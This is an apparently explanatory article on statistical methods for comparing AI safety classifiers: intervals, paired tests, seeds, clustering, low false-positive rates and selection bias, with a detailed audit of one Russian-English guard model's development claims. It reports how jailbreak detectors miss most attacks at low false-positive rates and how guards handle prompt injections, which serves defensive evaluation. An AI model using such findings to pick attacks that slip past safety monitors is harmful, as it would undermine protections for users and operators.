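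Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example of uncertainty that repeated runs don't measure. One model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. If each model always gives the same answers, every rerun shows the same two-point gap. But each model's score would typically change by about five points on a different set of 100 questions.

Reveron-Fonseca shows this limit in real data. The study trained two agent designs with 30 seeds each and tested them on 64 maps, which correspond to items. Having only 64 maps was enough to make the weaker design's score uncertain by about 7 points either way, so no number of seeds could have reduced the margin to 5 points. By the same formula, reaching that margin would take at least 140 maps.

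The size of the seed term varies a lot between kinds of model. In Jordan's fully trained image classifiers it was close to zero, and nearly all the variation between runs was interaction, which a larger test set shrinks. Some of Kramár and colleagues' probes had a large seed term. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a case closer to guard models, a language model fine-tuned repeatedly with the same data and settings. The variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance that papers usually report.

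Like StepGuard's repeats, reruns of a fixed model give no information about the seed term. In *Safety-Flag*, a July 2026 benchmark of content moderators, Hu reran language models with three seeds. The standard deviations of their error rates were at most 1.2 points, and usually zero, because the models always chose their most likely verdict. Models that sample their replies are less stable. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave four chatbots 876 harmful prompts under 20 sampling settings. Depending on the chatbot, between 18% and 28% of the prompts did not always get the same kind of response. A guard that writes out its reasoning before a verdict could vary in the same way, and averaging several verdicts per item would reduce that noise.

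### Intervals for rates and for paired verdicts

For a single error rate, the textbook interval is the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works badly when errors are few. If a guard misses 3 of 100 harmful prompts, the interval runs from −0.3% to 6.3%, and if it misses none, the interval has no width at all. Wilson's interval avoids both problems. For a rate p on n items, with z = 1.96, its limits are

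(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 misses in 100, Wilson's 95% interval is 1.0% to 8.5%. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. The coverage of Wilson's interval stayed close to 95%.

Safety test sets are small enough for sampling error to matter. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that common jailbreak test sets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%. For a guard with a recall of 0.85, the 95% margin of error is roughly 7 percentage points either way with 100 prompts and 3 points with 500.

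Comparing two such intervals by eye is a poor way to judge a gain, because it ignores the fact that both classifiers met the same items. Suppose two guards label the same 1,000 items. The old one gets 850 right and the new one 865. The new guard corrects 40 of the old one's mistakes and makes 25 new ones. The other 935 items don't affect the difference, so the calculation needs only the changed ones:

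gain = (40 − 25) / 1,000 = 1.5 points

standard error = √(40 + 25 − 15²/1,000) / 1,000 = 0.8 points

The 95% interval is about −0.1 to 3.1 points. If each guard had labelled a separate set of 1,000 items, the standard error would have been 1.6 points, so pairing reduces it as much here as collecting nearly four times as many items would. Miller (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and recommends paired differences wherever two models answer the same questions.

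If each changed item were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 40–25 would occur with probability 0.08, which is the exact p-value from McNemar's test. A reader can compute it from those two counts but not from the two accuracies, because 850 and 865 correct answers could also result from 15 improvements and no new mistakes, which would be very strong evidence of a difference. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), which studies refusals by models that accept images, therefore gives both counts for every comparison. It also uses Newcombe's interval for the difference, the paired counterpart of Wilson's interval.

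A team should make the same calculation separately for harmful and safe items. If most of the 40 improvements are harmful items and most of the 25 new mistakes are safe ones, the new guard may simply flag more items. Other metrics need different methods. For two AUROCs on the same items, *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) recommends DeLong's method, which allows for the correlation between them. The same guide lists no exact interval for scores averaged over cross-validation folds, which is consistent with the poor coverage Roth measured. Wilson's formula doesn't apply to F1 because F1 is not a simple proportion, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals instead. Resampling the items is a common alternative, but *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) advises against it for sets of fewer than 100 items.

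A team can also work out beforehand how many items it needs. To have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level, the true gain must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80%). If the classifiers disagree on a share d of items, that requires

N = 7.85 × d / gain²

Detecting a true gain of 1.5 points takes about 2,300 items if the two classifiers disagree on 6.5% of them. With only 1,000 items, the team would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting it. Detecting a one-point gain with 10% disagreement takes about 7,900 items, far more than most guard benchmarks contain.

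### When items share a source

All of these formulas treat items as independent. Jailbreak collections often violate this assumption because they contain many requests wrapped in one template or many rewordings of one request. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied a collection in which the prompts of one attack family all contain the same underlying request and differ mainly in the odd string of characters at the end. Testing a detector on 500 of these prompts provides almost no information about how it handles that attack on other requests. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a second set, which applies the attack to 850 different requests.

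If each source supplies m items, and ρ is the correlation between results on two items from the same source, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In the earlier example of 500 jailbreaks built from a dozen templates, m is about 42. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is about 13, and the 500 prompts give about as much information as 38 independent ones. For a paired comparison, ρ should be the correlation between per-prompt differences in the two classifiers' scores, which may be lower than the correlation between either classifier's own scores.

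Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of a language model's score between draws was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 10 problems from each of 10 templates. Intervals that ignored the templates were equally wide in both cases, and with 10 templates the nominal 95% interval contained the right score only 51% of the time.

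The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds up the differences within each source before squaring them, so items that change together count as one large change. In the example with 1,000 items, suppose the items are 200 requests in five wordings each, and all five wordings of a request always change together. The 40 improvements then come from 8 requests and the 25 new mistakes from 5. The standard error rises from 0.8 to 1.8 points, and the p-value from 0.08 to 0.58. On one reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one.

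Clustered methods need a reasonable number of sources. When Qiu resampled whole templates, the 95% interval contained the right score 85% of the time with ten templates. On a software benchmark, intervals from resampling whole code repositories contained it 53% of the time with two repositories and 0% with one, because a single source provides no evidence about how sources differ. Estimating ρ from other data and widening the ordinary interval to match restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. A guard team with only a few templates could estimate ρ from results on an earlier, more varied benchmark and widen its interval in the same way.

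Labels can also be a shared source of error. If one language model labelled every item, its biases affect all the labels, and adding items doesn't average those biases away. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated how much results depend on the choice of judge model and the wording of its prompt. In applications that included safety, standard errors that ignored these choices were 53% to 70% too small. Arawjo found that even when the judge agrees well with human labellers, tests on its raw scores can produce false findings, and recommends having people label a random subset, then using it to estimate and subtract the judge's bias.

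### How many seeds a claim about a recipe needs

The calculation for seeds works in the same way. If each recipe's score has a standard deviation of σ between seeds, the difference between two averages over S seeds has a standard error of σ × √(2/S). Making the true gain 2.8 times as large as that requires

S = 15.7 × (σ / gain)²

Detecting a gain of σ, the spread between seeds, therefore takes 16 seeds per recipe, and detecting a gain of σ/2 takes 63. For a gain of 2σ the formula gives 4, but 6 would be safer because so few runs give an unreliable estimate of σ. Here σ includes the seed term and the interaction, since both vary between runs on a fixed test set, but not the item term.

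F1 had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across the three runs that Oblakov and colleagues reported. If a rival recipe varied as much, showing a one-point gain would take 19 seeds per recipe, and showing a half-point gain would take 76. Few guard developers train that many models.

Even these numbers are very rough, because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for σ after three seeds is 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate. For a measured spread of 1.1 points, σ could be from 0.6 to 6.9 points, and detecting a one-point gain could take from 6 to about 750 seeds. With ten seeds, the interval narrows to 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, suggest planning with an upper confidence limit for σ from the pilot runs, because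 in their experiments the point estimate often led to too few runs.

Knopov and Shvai mainly address the opposite claim, that two methods perform equally well. Developers often make this claim for a smaller or faster guard. A non-significant difference doesn't support it, because a test with two seeds would miss most real differences. They recommend fixing a margin in advance and claiming equivalence only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside it. They applied this to an earlier comparison in which two training methods, run twice each, had AUROCs within 0.006 of each other. With a margin of 0.01, an experiment of that size had about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

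Giving both recipes the same seeds can reduce the number of runs needed. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) shows that the reduction depends on c, the correlation between the two recipes' scores across seeds. The formula for S is multiplied by (1 − c), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of seeds. Pairing doesn't help if the correlation is zero, and it is worse than using separate seeds if the correlation is negative. In Sharma's economic simulation, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99.

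Classifiers may not behave like that simulation. Pairing should help when the same seed gives both recipes the same starting weights and data order, as it might if they differ only in a small part of the training data. If the architectures differ, the same seed can produce unrelated starting weights. Pairing may help little, as with Reveron-Fonseca's two agent designs. Their scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points between seeds, so the gap between independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 12 points. With matched seeds, the standard deviation of the gap was almost as large. Detecting a 5-point gap would still have taken 43 pairs of runs, a 10-point gap 11 pairs, and a 20-point gap 3 pairs.

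### False positive rates near zero

Nearly all of a chatbot's traffic is harmless, so operators need very low false positive rates (FPRs), which take a lot of data to measure. If a classifier's true FPR is f, the chance that it raises no false alarms on n safe items is (1 − f)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% once f exceeds about 3/n, so if a classifier raises no false alarms on n safe items, we can be 95% confident that its FPR is below about 3/n. With no false alarms on 500 safe prompts, the FPR could still be as high as 0.6%.

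To show in this way that a classifier meets Cunningham and colleagues' target refusal rate of 0.1%, a team would need 3,000 safe prompts without a single false alarm. Even a classifier with an FPR of 0.05% would fail this test 78% of the time. Comparing two low rates takes more prompts. Distinguishing an FPR of 0.2% from one of 0.1% with 80% power takes about 8,000 safe prompts if the better classifier raises false alarms only on prompts where the worse one also does, and about 24,000 if the two never raise a false alarm on the same prompt.

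AUROC is a poor measure of performance at low FPRs. It averages recall over every FPR from 0 to 100%, so the region below 1% contributes at most 0.01. A detector that catches no attacks at FPRs below 5% and every attack at higher FPRs has an AUROC of 0.95.

Tehabsim and colleagues found gaps of this kind in practice. They tested four jailbreak detectors that read a chatbot's internal signals, on four chatbots and twelve families of attack. They set each threshold on prompts from real users, aiming for an FPR of 1% or 5%. The highest average AUROC was 0.962, but at 1% none of these detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. The results for one chatbot, Llama 3, show how the order can change:

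| Detector | Mean AUROC | Attacks caught at 1% FPR | Attacks caught at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% |

The detector with the highest AUROC catches fewer than half as many attacks as the simple linear probe at a 1% false positive rate (FPR). Tehabsim and colleagues warn against treating their results as a ranking, partly because they had to adapt some of the detectors. But the two measures order these detectors differently, which is why anyone comparing classifiers needs to state the FPR at which the operator will run them.

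These figures also have wide margins of error. An FPR of 1% on the 500 safe prompts used for checking is five false alarms, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.4% to 2.3%. A small error in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks a classifier catches, because prompts from one attack family tend to get similar scores. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for one family but caught only 11.4% of it with the threshold set for a 5% FPR. The actual FPR was 5.4%, and raising it to 7.6%, or eleven more false alarms in 500, would have caught the entire family.

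An interval, however narrow, applies only to items of the same kind as those tested. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to give a 5% FPR on a curated set of instructions, but its FPR on real users' prompts was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chatbot.

### Many comparisons and the winner's interval

At a 5% significance level, a test comparing two equally good classifiers has a one in twenty chance of a false positive. The ranking by Harsh and colleagues covers 14 guards, which makes 91 pairs. If all 14 were equally good, an average of about 4.6 pairs would differ significantly by chance.

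The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method gives the same protection and finds more real differences. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m (where m is the number of comparisons), the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. Suppose a new guard beats an old one on four benchmarks, with p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200. Holm's limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two gains pass and the third fails. Only the first would pass under Bonferroni's method, and the first three would pass with no correction.

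The value of m has to include every comparison the team planned, even those it didn't complete. Reveron-Fonseca planned three main comparisons, ran two, and still corrected for three. The plan also set a minimum size for each effect. One comparison was significant after correction, but Reveron-Fonseca counted it as unsupported because the gap was 3.3 points and the planned minimum was 15.

None of these methods removes selection noise if the winner was chosen on the same items. In the earlier example of 20 equally good versions with independent errors, Wilson's 95% interval around the winner's score contains the true recall of 0.85 only 60% of the time (0.975 to the power of 20). More items would narrow the interval and shrink the inflation in the winner's score in the same proportion, so the coverage would stay at 60%.

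Selection can happen before a tester sees the classifier. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with about 50 seeds on each of four chatbots. In MTK, the seed determines which reference prompts the detector uses and which attacks it faces. The seeds set in the published code ranked first on three chatbots and second on the fourth. If the developers had picked seeds arbitrarily, the chance of ranking that high on all four would be less than one in a million. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers chose the seeds. An interval computed from those four runs alone would still be misleading about what the method usually achieves.

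### What to report

Most evaluation papers report too little for readers to make any of these calculations. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 experts of 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024, found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Beyer and colleagues likewise found that safety evaluations rarely report uncertainty. The methods are easy to obtain. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing language models, consists entirely of routines that are decades old.

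For a claim that one safety classifier is better than another, a report should include:

- whether the claim concerns the trained model or the recipe, and whether the error bar covers items, seeds or both
- the number of harmful and safe items, the errors on each with Wilson intervals, and the number of separate templates or source requests
- how many items changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, or preferably every verdict
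- the score of every training run, and what the seed changed
- recall at a stated FPR, with the number of false alarms behind it and the data that set the threshold
- the number of versions and comparisons the team tried, and whether the test items helped choose the winner

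## One guard model's development record, read closely

Oblakov and colleagues released HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the Russian and English guard from the worked example on F1, in September 2026 with an unusually full account of how they built it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a general language model with 0.6 billion parameters, on 464,092 labelled messages, about 60% of them in Russian. One training run takes about five and a half hours on a single A100 GPU.

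They also describe changes that failed, results from retraining with other seeds, and an audit of how much their training data overlaps with the tests. Most guard developers publish much less. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, report that their guard leads Qwen's by 0.001 in average F1 on multilingual prompts, based on single scores without intervals. They fairly call this near parity, and their guard trails on six of the eight scores that make up the average. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, conclude that blending a little of a general chat model into their guard improves it. In three of their four comparisons, the gain in F1 is 0.3 points or less.

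### Three open sets and one reserved set

Oblakov and colleagues used four sets of their own choosing:

| Set | Language | Items scored | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| robustness-test | Russian | 10,934 requests, 945 replies | Development |
| RU-categories | Russian | 7,480 requests and replies on 17 topics | Development |
| Aegis-2.0 | English | 1,964 requests, 813 replies | Development |
| insecure-prompts | Russian | 156 requests, 156 replies | Reserved until the model was final |

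The team used the three development sets to help decide which changes to keep, and it warns that the results may be optimistic for that reason. It did not record how often it scored versions on each set. Without those counts and the scores of the versions it dropped, nobody can estimate the selection noise.

The 6,355 disguised requests in robustness-test come from only 795 original prompts, 345 harmful and 450 safe. The team rewrote each original in eight ways, including random capitals, inserted symbols, Latin transliteration and informal wording.

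### A gain of 0.003

The team's last accepted change rebalanced the share of harmful examples within each kind of disguise in the training data. F1 on the disguised requests rose from 0.849 to 0.852, equivalent to about 20 fewer false alarms on 3,599 safe prompts.

Sampling error could easily produce a gain of that size between two trained models. If the old and new models disagreed on 5% of the disguised prompts, the difference in their error counts would typically vary by about 18 by chance. The true figure is likely to be higher, because the eight versions of a prompt probably succeed or fail together to some extent. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, it would be about 31. Serving software can also change the counts by a similar amount. When Oblakov and colleagues ran the released weights through two set-ups, the counts on these prompts differed by 25 false alarms and 15 misses.

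The evidence that the new recipe is better is weaker still. The new recipe's three-seed mean of 0.844 is below the single score of 0.849 from the old recipe. By the power formula for seeds, with the standard deviation of 0.011, detecting a gain of 0.003 would take

15.7 × (0.011 / 0.003)² ≈ 210 seeds per recipe

or about 2,300 GPU-hours in total. Even at the bottom of the 95% interval for the spread, the answer would be 57 seeds per recipe.

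The published mean and standard deviation, together with the released model's 0.852, imply that the other two runs scored about 0.849 and 0.831. If the team had trained one of those first, it would have seen either no gain or a loss of nearly two points.

The team released the first of three runs rather than choosing the best, but a milder kind of selection could still have occurred. The team was deciding at the time whether to keep the rebalanced data. If it would have dropped the change after a bad first run, the first runs kept under that rule would tend to have scored well partly by chance. The table compares the released run with the average of the other two. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the "unsafe" and "safe" labels.

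| Measure | Released run | Mean and standard deviation, 3 seeds | Implied mean of the other 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, the same prompts undisguised | 0.946 | 0.938 ± 0.008 | 0.934 |
| F1, disguised requests | 0.852 | 0.844 ± 0.011 | 0.840 |
| Macro-F1, disguised requests | 0.866 | 0.860 ± 0.008 | 0.857 |
| Macro-F1, RU-categories | 0.937 | 0.939 ± 0.004 | 0.940 |
| Macro-F1, Aegis-2.0 | 0.813 | 0.801 ± 0.010 | 0.795 |

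The released run leads on four of the five measures, as one would expect after some selection. But its lead of 0.012 in F1 on disguised requests is smaller than the lead's standard error of about 0.013, so chance explains it just as well.

A spread of 1.1 points is large for a guard model, but not unheard of. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.10 to 1.08 points over three seeds, depending on the training and test data. Three seeds can be enough when the gain is much larger than the spread. *RealGuard* (2026) reports gains of 0.96 to 1.76 points in average F1 over an earlier guard, GuardReasoner, at three model sizes. Its test statistics imply that the standard deviation between seeds is only 0.12 to 0.20 points, and all three gains remain significant after Holm's correction. The test treats GuardReasoner's scores as fixed, so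 it compares RealGuard's training recipe with particular trained GuardReasoner models.

### Keyboard-layout prompts

The rebalancing had much larger effects on one disguise, in which the text looks as if someone had typed Russian with the keyboard set to English. The published rates imply roughly these counts:

| | Before rebalancing | After rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| Safe prompts flagged | 161 of 450 (0.358) | 118 of 450 (0.262) |
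| Harmful prompts missed | 21 of 345 (0.061) | 43 of 345 (0.125) |
| F1 | 0.781 | 0.790 |

Without both models' verdicts on each prompt, the best available method is to calculate standard errors as if the models had labelled separate prompts, which probably overstates the errors. This gives standard errors of 3.1 points for the change in FPR and 2.2 points for the change in FNR. The 9.6-point fall in FPR and the 6.4-point rise in FNR are each about three standard errors, so sampling error is unlikely to explain either. If we treat them as picked from 16 changes (two error rates for each of eight disguises), the fall in FPR is still significant after Holm's correction, but the rise in FNR narrowly misses significance.

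These prompts alone would have raised F1 on all the disguised requests from about 0.850 to 0.852. Most of the headline gain may therefore come from a trade-off in which the guard raised 43 fewer false alarms but missed twice as many harmful requests. Raising the old model's threshold might have had much the same effect. Comparing the two models' recall at the same FPR would show whether the new one is better at telling harmful layout-swapped prompts from safe ones.

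It is also unclear whether the recipe caused the change, because the published seed results aren't broken down by disguise. If the FPR on layout-swapped prompts had a standard deviation of 3.4 points between seeds, a 9.6-point difference between two single runs would be only twice the standard deviation expected for such a difference. For the FNR, a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds would give the same ratio. Spreads of that size are plausible for a few hundred difficult prompts, given that F1 on all 6,355 prompts varies by 1.1 points.

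Earlier in the same work, Oblakov and colleagues fitted the development set in a different way. One early model missed 67.5% of the harmful layout-swapped prompts. They found that their training data and development set used different substitution tables. The training table turned five Russian letters into punctuation marks, while the development table left them unchanged. They changed the training table to match the development set, and after the later rebalancing the released model missed 12.5%. They caution that the two models also differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

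On a standard Russian keyboard, those five letters share keys with punctuation marks, so the old training table was closer to what a real typing mistake produces. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to the development set. Neither new seeds nor more prompts made with the same table would reveal this.

### What the reserved set can show

Oblakov and colleagues changed nothing after scoring the frozen model on insecure-prompts. The set contains 156 conversations in which the user attempts an attack, usually a jailbreak. The assistant's replies are harmful in 85 cases and safe in 71.

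The guard caught 142 of the 156 attacks, for an FNR of 0.090. This is lower than its FNR on requests in robustness-test (0.114) and Aegis-2.0 (0.206). But every request in the set is an attack, so the set can't measure how often the guard blocks legitimate users. These attacks may also be easier to catch, so the lower FNR doesn't show that the development scores were free of selection noise.

On the replies, the guard flagged 40 of the 71 safe ones:

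| Set | Safe replies | FPR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| robustness-test | 884 | 0.043 (0.031–0.058) |
| Aegis-2.0 | 419 | 0.193 (0.158–0.234) |
| insecure-prompts | 71 | 0.563 (0.448–0.673) |

Even with only 71 replies in the reserved set, its interval is far above the other two, so the low FPR on the development sets did not transfer. Selection noise can't explain the gap of 0.52. The standard error of the FPR on robustness-test is about 0.007, so the luckiest of 1,000 equally good versions would have a measured FPR only about 0.02 below its true FPR.

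The kind of reply is a more likely cause. The reserved replies continue role-play scenes from jailbreak attempts, and the team labelled them safe when they contained nothing harmful. The guard flagged 22 of 40 refusals and 18 of 31 replies that harmlessly played along. The team also gave the guard each reply without the request that prompted it, in the position meant for a user's message. In normal use, the guard would receive the whole exchange and classify the reply as the assistant's. Switching to that format on Aegis-2.0 only changed macro-F1 on replies from 0.807 to 0.799, but Oblakov and colleagues didn't try it on the reserved set.

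This mix of items differs from that of the development sets, so the result can't measure selection noise, and Oblakov and colleagues call it a stress test.

### Third place out of 35

Oblakov and colleagues also compared HiveTraceGuard-Pro with 34 other guards on 19 groups of benchmarks, running each guard once. They ranked all 35 by the geometric mean of their group scores. HiveTraceGuard-Pro came third with 0.7432, just ahead of Shieldstral with 0.7420.

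HiveTraceGuard-Pro leads Shieldstral by very few verdicts. It missed nine of the 100 harmful prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, one of the 19 groups, and three more misses there would have put it behind. Oblakov and colleagues point out that the gap is about a ninth of their seed spread. That spread is for a single score, and an average over 19 groups should vary less. But even if the groups varied independently by a similar relative amount, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.002 between seeds, still larger than the gap.

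The choice of benchmarks matters more than either source of noise. The team built three of the 19 groups and used them during development. On the 16 public groups alone, the guard's score falls to 0.7153 and four guards rank above it, including Shieldstral with 0.7281. Its third place therefore depends on how much weight a reader gives to the team's own tests. The drop doesn't measure selection noise, because a guard designed for disguised Russian text should do relatively well on such text, and the 16 public groups still include one development set, Aegis-2.0.

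One of those three groups contains 4,417 prompt injections in Russian and the same attacks translated into English. The guard missed four of the Russian ones, a recall of 0.999 and the best result among the 15 guards compared in detail. But Oblakov and colleagues found that at least 27.1% of these prompts overlap with their training data, because they had also trained the guard on the collection's original source. When they removed the overlapping prompts, recall changed by less than 0.001. Memorised copies therefore can't account for the score, although the remaining prompts come from the same source and may resemble the training data. The team says the score should not count as an independent estimate.

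Recall is 0.88 on the English translations. Qwen's own 0.6-billion-parameter guard has a larger gap between the two languages (0.894 in Russian and 0.73 in English), so overlap may not explain the difference.

Overlap made little difference to scores on the other benchmarks the team rescored. Exact copies made up 199 of the Aegis-2.0 prompts, and removing them left F1 at 0.823. The reserved set's overlap with the training data is unknown because the team did not include that set in the later audit. The team had filtered its training data against the reserved set, but the same filtering left 21.3% of the Aegis-2.0 prompts overlapping.

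### The rounds that the team rejected

After the release, Oblakov and colleagues tried six more rounds of changes. They compared each new version with the released model on the same prompts and required it to do no worse, but none passed. Three rounds added training examples for replies, which reduced one kind of error on disguised text but increased the other. Averaging the weights of several models gave no gain. The team also considered training on a larger model's verdicts, but in a trial that model flagged 82.7% of safe layout-swapped prompts, compared with 25.3% for HiveTraceGuard-Pro.

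The last round aimed to reduce false alarms. It cut the FPR on OR-Bench-hard, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful, from 0.61 to 0.20, and the FPR on layout-swapped prompts from 0.262 to 0.222. But the FNR on disguised harmful prompts rose from 0.097 to 0.116, a significant increase after Holm's correction, and the team kept the released model.

Because the team adopted none of these versions, the six rounds cannot have inflated the released model's scores. The paired comparison with a correction for multiple tests is much stronger evidence than two separate F1 scores. But each test compared two trained models, so a good recipe could have failed because of an unlucky seed. The released model's F1 on disguised requests is also 0.008 above its own recipe's average, so an equally good recipe would typically score lower than the released model.

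The rule also reflects a judgement about which errors matter. The team rejected a change that greatly reduced false alarms because it raised misses by 1.9 points, yet it had earlier accepted a rebalancing that raised misses on layout-swapped prompts by 6.4 points. A separate limit on misses for those prompts would probably have blocked the released model too.

Some differences in the record are so large that one run of each version is probably enough. When the team removed layout-swapped examples from the training data of an earlier model, macro-F1 on its development mix fell from 0.836 to 0.735. When it replaced the model's one-word answer with a conventional classification layer, macro-F1 on requests fell from 0.898 to 0.822. If these scores vary between seeds about as much as macro-F1 on disguised requests does, the differences are roughly nine and seven standard deviations.

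### Which claims stand

Oblakov and colleagues supply many of the caveats behind these verdicts themselves.

| Claim | Evidence | Does it stand? |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing improved F1 on disguised requests | 0.849 to 0.852, one run each; seed spread 0.011 | No, for either the trained models or the recipes |
| Rebalancing reduced false alarms on layout-swapped prompts and increased misses | FPR 0.358 to 0.262, FNR 0.061 to 0.125, one run each | Probably for the trained models; open for the recipes |
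| Layout-swapped training examples help on the development mix | Macro-F1 0.735 without them, 0.836 with them | Yes, though on an earlier model |
| A one-word answer works better than a classification layer | Macro-F1 0.898 against 0.822 on the same requests | Yes, for this model and training data |
| The guard catches attacks that played no part in development | 142 of 156 | Yes for similar attacks, if overlap with training is small; no evidence on over-blocking |
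| The guard rarely flags safe replies | FPR 0.043 and 0.193 on development sets, 0.563 on the reserved set | Not for role-play replies |
| The guard ranks third of 35 | 0.7432 against 0.7420, one run each | No; it ranks fifth on the public groups |
| The guard catches 99.9% of Russian prompt injections | 4 misses in 4,417, with at least 27.1% overlap | Only for prompts from a source used in training |
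| The round aimed at false alarms increased misses | FNR 0.097 to 0.116, significant in a paired test | Yes for the trained model; open for the recipe |

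## What can be corrected when only the reused data exist

Many teams have no held-out set like the one Oblakov and colleagues kept. They have only a development set that they have scored on many times and the version that scored best on it. What they can still learn from that set depends on how they arrived at that version and what they recorded along the way.

### Choosing on one half and confirming on the other

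If development hasn't started, the simplest precaution is to split the data at random, choose between versions on one half and score only the winner on the other. In the earlier example, 20 equally good guards each have a true recall of 0.85, and there are 500 harmful prompts. On the 250 prompts used for choosing, the winner will score about 0.042 too high. On the other 250, its expected score is 0.85, because those prompts didn't influence which version won.

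Splitting the prompts in half leaves the team with less data at each step. The confirming score has a standard error of 0.023 instead of 0.016, and the team is more likely to miss the best version when it chooses on 250 prompts. The second half can also confirm only one choice. If the winner scores lower than hoped and the team tries the runner-up there, the second half has become a development set too.

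Nested cross-validation uses the data more fully. For a team choosing among 20 probe configurations, it works like this:

1. Split the data into five parts and set one aside.
2. Run the whole choosing procedure on the other four parts. Cross-validate all 20 configurations there, keep the best one and retrain it on all four parts.
3. Score the resulting probe on the part set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside, and average the five scores.

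The team then runs the choosing procedure once on all the data to get the probe it will deploy. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues, 2017) gives the number of training runs as K²C + K + 1 for K parts and C configurations, which is 506 here. That many runs is easy for probes, but at five and a half hours per run, as for HiveTraceGuard-Pro, they would take up to 2,800 GPU-hours.

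Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested nested cross-validation on simulated gene data. Each dataset had 40 samples with 6,000 measurements per sample, and the two classes did not differ, so the true error rate of any classifier was 50%. When they tuned a classifier by ordinary cross-validation, the error estimate for the best setting averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier and 41.7% for another. Nested cross-validation gave 54.2% for the first type.

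Setting aside one sample at a time is a more likely cause of the extra 4.2 points than the slightly smaller training sets to which Varma and Simon attribute them. On data without any signal, a larger training set wouldn't help. Removing one of 20 samples from a class leaves that class in the minority, which biases the classifier towards the other class, the wrong answer for the removed sample. Setting aside larger parts with balanced classes largely avoids this.

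The tuning has to be repeated inside every round. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, used 13 datasets to compare tuning once on all the data with tuning again in each round. Tuning once made the error rate look lower on all 13, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, although the classifier had only two settings to tune.

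This bias doesn't cancel out when a team treats two methods the same way. Cawley and Talbot examined a common shortcut that tunes on five of the random splits and applies the median settings to all of them. On a heart-disease dataset, it lowered the measured error rate of one classifier by 1.01 points and that of another by 0.27. Classifiers whose tuning is least reliable gain the most from such shortcuts.

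A nested score describes the selection procedure. The five rounds may pick five different configurations, and the team deploys none of the five resulting probes. The score can therefore support a claim about a recipe that includes the selection rule, but it is only indirect evidence about a particular trained model.

### When developers already know the data

Both methods assume that the team divides the data before using it. Suppose the team scores 20 versions on all 500 prompts, picks the winner, and only then splits the prompts at random into two halves. The winner's overall score is the average of its scores on the two halves, so if the overall score is 0.030 too high, the score on each half will also be 0.030 too high on average. Using one half to confirm the result therefore repeats the error. Cawley and Talbot describe the same mistake in studies that first tune settings on all the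 data and then re-split it for the evaluation.

A team that kept every version's verdicts can get a less biased score by choosing the best version on one half of the development set and scoring it on the other half. This works if the team would have built the same versions whatever the scores, but it fails under adaptive reuse. For example, Oblakov and colleagues changed their training data to match the letter substitutions in their development set, and any random half of that set contains the same substitutions. Nested cross-validation has the same limit because it can rerun only automated steps, so it can't undo a developer's decision to add training examples after reading the errors.

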